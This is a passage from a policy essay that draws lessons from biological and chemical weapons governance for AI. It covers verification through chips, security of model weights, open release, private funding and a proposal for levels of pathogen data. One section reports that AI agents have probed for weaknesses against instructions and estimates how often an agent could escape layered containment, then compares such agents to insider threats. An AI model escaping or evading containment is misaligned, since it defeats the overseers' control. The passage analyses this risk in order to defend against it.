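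To reduce this problem, ChinaTalk distinguishes agreements that only make sense if both sides comply from steps that each side would want to take anyway. Neither government wants terrorists to have a pathogen, for example, so each can require DNA screening without knowing whether the other has done so. They can build some trust this way before they attempt an agreement that needs inspectors. The approach fits the biological record, since Nixon ended the American program without waiting for a Soviet promise. But it can't produce the long slowdown that Lifland wants, because each side would worry about slowing down alone.

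### High value and visible hardware

The BWC banned weapons that few governments wanted, whereas most large governments and companies want AI. Calvin's complaints about Anthropic include deals for $500 billion of computing. Özcan and her colleagues mention allegations that China used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited. The lesson that countries can agree to give up a whole class of technology therefore applies much less to AI.

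The biological record still applies to narrow uses of AI that have little legitimate value, such as designing a pathogen to kill people. For these uses, the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model than the early history of the Biological Weapons Convention, because chemicals, like AI, are extremely valuable. Its negotiators banned the use of chemicals for weapons and let the chemical industry keep operating, subject to inspection.

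Nixon's example may even count against an AI developer stopping alone. He could renounce biological weapons unilaterally because the United States still had nuclear weapons. If the most cautious AI developer stopped alone, it would have no such fallback, and a less careful rival might build the next model. A developer with only a slight lead gives up more by stopping than the United States did by renouncing biological weapons, though other companies might also follow its example.

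Compliance looks easier to verify in AI than in biology. A secret weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant, and its staff can destroy the evidence quickly. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of chips, along with the buildings, cooling and power needed to run them. Inspectors could count the chips much as the OPCW counts chemical shells, so the case for inspection is stronger for AI than for biology.

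The inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing, because the same data centre can train a dangerous model or run an online shop. The BWC has long had the same difficulty in judging purpose, and Anthropic's 14-day rule already has it too. The company won't use a new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable, but it exempts safety and security work, and Anthropic itself decides which projects qualify. Visible hardware also matters less once training is over, since people need far fewer chips to use a finished model than to create it.

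### Copies, skill and speed

Health officials made the world safer by confining the known stocks of smallpox virus to two laboratories. AI developers can follow this example only until they release a model. Before then, the weights may be kept in a few guarded data centres, and Anthropic has begun to require restricted computers for its most sensitive models. Theft is the main danger, so keeping the weights in few places makes even more sense than it does for viruses.

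Once a company publishes a model's weights, the lesson no longer applies, because anyone can copy them perfectly at almost no cost. Özcan and her colleagues stress that nobody can recall a released model and that users can remove its safeguards with further training. They also note that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another freely releases a similar one. The horsepox paper raised the same problem, because authors rejected by one journal could submit to another. Any rule about releasing weights therefore has to cover every capable developer. Otherwise, the least careful one will determine what becomes available.

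Copying also makes it easier for groups like Aum Shinrikyo to overcome the lack of skill that has held them back. A secret group that downloads a capable model gets the same advice as everyone else, and for crimes such as hacking it needs no laboratory. Biology still offers some protection, as the trial with novices suggested, because the user has to do the physical work. But the lesson that amateurs will probably fail does not carry over to AI in general, because each new model may make more of them competent.

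Biological and chemical rules have often taken more than a decade to change. An AI rule that names particular models or test scores could be out of date before it takes effect. Broad definitions like the BWC's last longer than detailed lists, so legislators could define AI dangers by what a model can do and let a technical agency update the tests.

Delay is also a greater disadvantage when a technology advances quickly. According to Mathur, Amodei puts Chinese models generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If a waiting period of 60 to 90 days delayed the next American model by its full length and Chinese developers did not wait, the American lead would shrink by between a sixth and a half. If China adopted the same rule, neither country would lose ground to the other.

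The absence of a catastrophe so far is even weaker evidence of safety for AI than for biology. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If nobody has used such a model to cause a catastrophe in the four years since, the rule used earlier for biological attacks gives an upper bound of three catastrophes every four years. That bound also assumes a constant risk, but today's models are far more capable than those of 2022.

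### Private companies and disobedient systems

NIH could enforce its laboratory rules because it paid for most of the research. AI companies mostly use their own and their investors' money, so governments have no grants to withdraw. Private research is a gap in American biosafety policy and in NSTM-6, but most leading AI work is private. The lesson that funders can enforce safety rules therefore applies much less to AI. Governments would instead have to rely on laws, their own purchases or control of the chip supply.

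The small number of leading companies makes up for some of this. Six of them could sign an accord in one room, much as the scientists at Asilomar could agree on rules at one conference. But the companies compete directly for customers and staff, which makes them harder to restrain than to organise. According to Baker Botts, the accord does not appear to apply to the rest of the industry.

Specialised AI tools for biology are more dispersed than general-purpose models. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis that found 1,107 of these tools in 76 countries. Among 57 of the most advanced, 61.5 percent of those classified as potentially dangerous were fully open. The more dangerous tools were no harder to get than the others. An agreement among six large companies would do little to control them, so the analogy with a small scientific community applies to general-purpose models but not to specialised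 biology tools.

AI systems can act against their instructions, a risk with no real counterpart in biology. A virus may get through a torn glove, but it does not look for weaknesses. OpenAI's agents have looked for them, both when the company asked them to and when it didn't.

This makes layers of containment less reliable. Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if an AI agent gets past the first safeguard once in 100 attempts and then has a 50 percent chance of getting past each of the others, it will escape once in 400 attempts. Lipsitch and Inglesby made a similar objection when Fouchier multiplied the effects of his precautions, and it applies more strongly to a system that can look for the next flaw. Matching containment to risk still makes sense, but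 it requires larger margins and tests by people or agents who are trying to break out.

In biology, the closest comparison to a misbehaving AI agent is a dangerous insider, who already has access and knows the routines. Some of the safeguards against insiders also apply to AI. A developer can limit what each agent may do, require a second approval for risky actions and watch for unusual behaviour. It can also read an agent's records in more detail than any laboratory could monitor an employee. But background checks don't carry over, and a developer can't assume that bad insiders are rare. If one copy of a model behaves badly in some situation, hundreds of others may do so too, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

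For the same reason, rules that apply only when a company releases a model come too late. Most of the accidents described here happened during training or internal testing. Biosafety rules have always covered work inside the laboratory, and that lesson applies to AI with little change.

### Controls on pathogen data

AI models for biology learn from data about genes, proteins and experiments, and some of those data describe dangerous viruses. At the 50th anniversary meeting at Asilomar, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 4 covers data from which a model could learn how to make a potential pandemic virus spread more easily, cause worse disease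 or evade immunity better than known natural strains.

The name recalls biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond, and data from a BSL-4 laboratory need not belong in Level 4. Access to the most sensitive data would work roughly like this:

1. The organisation that holds the data checks who a researcher is and what the project is for.
2. The approved researcher sends a program to a secure computer system that contains the data, instead of downloading a copy.
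3. Staff check the results before they leave the system. A model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside.

Hospitals and universities already use such systems for medical records, though not for training large AI models.

Some evidence suggests that withholding data works. Two biological models performed worse on tasks involving viruses after their developers left out certain virus data. But when other researchers trained one of these models further on human viruses, it regained some of the missing ability. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering by developers is not enough. Bloomfield and colleagues see this as a reason to act earlier, because a developer's filter achieves little if anyone can download the same data and add them back.

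The proposal would apply only to newly created data, because nobody can take back published information. That difference between AI and biology is the one that most weakens other biological lessons. The proposal would also keep the most dangerous material in a few places, which worked for smallpox. If the controls held, developers might be able to publish more of their models' weights, since people who wanted to add the dangerous abilities would lack the data.

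The weakest part is Bloomfield and colleagues' assumption that laboratory measurements of how viruses behave will be especially important to models. They acknowledge that some models already make useful predictions from genetic sequences alone, and many of those sequences are public. If future models can learn enough from them, restricting new measurements will achieve much less, and the levels will need revising.

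Restrictions would also burden people who study outbreaks, so the group would lift them for any pathogen causing a serious epidemic. This exemption is sensible, but data released during an epidemic would stay public afterward. The scheme would need support from many countries, because a laboratory outside it could publish the same kind of measurements, and developers everywhere could use them.
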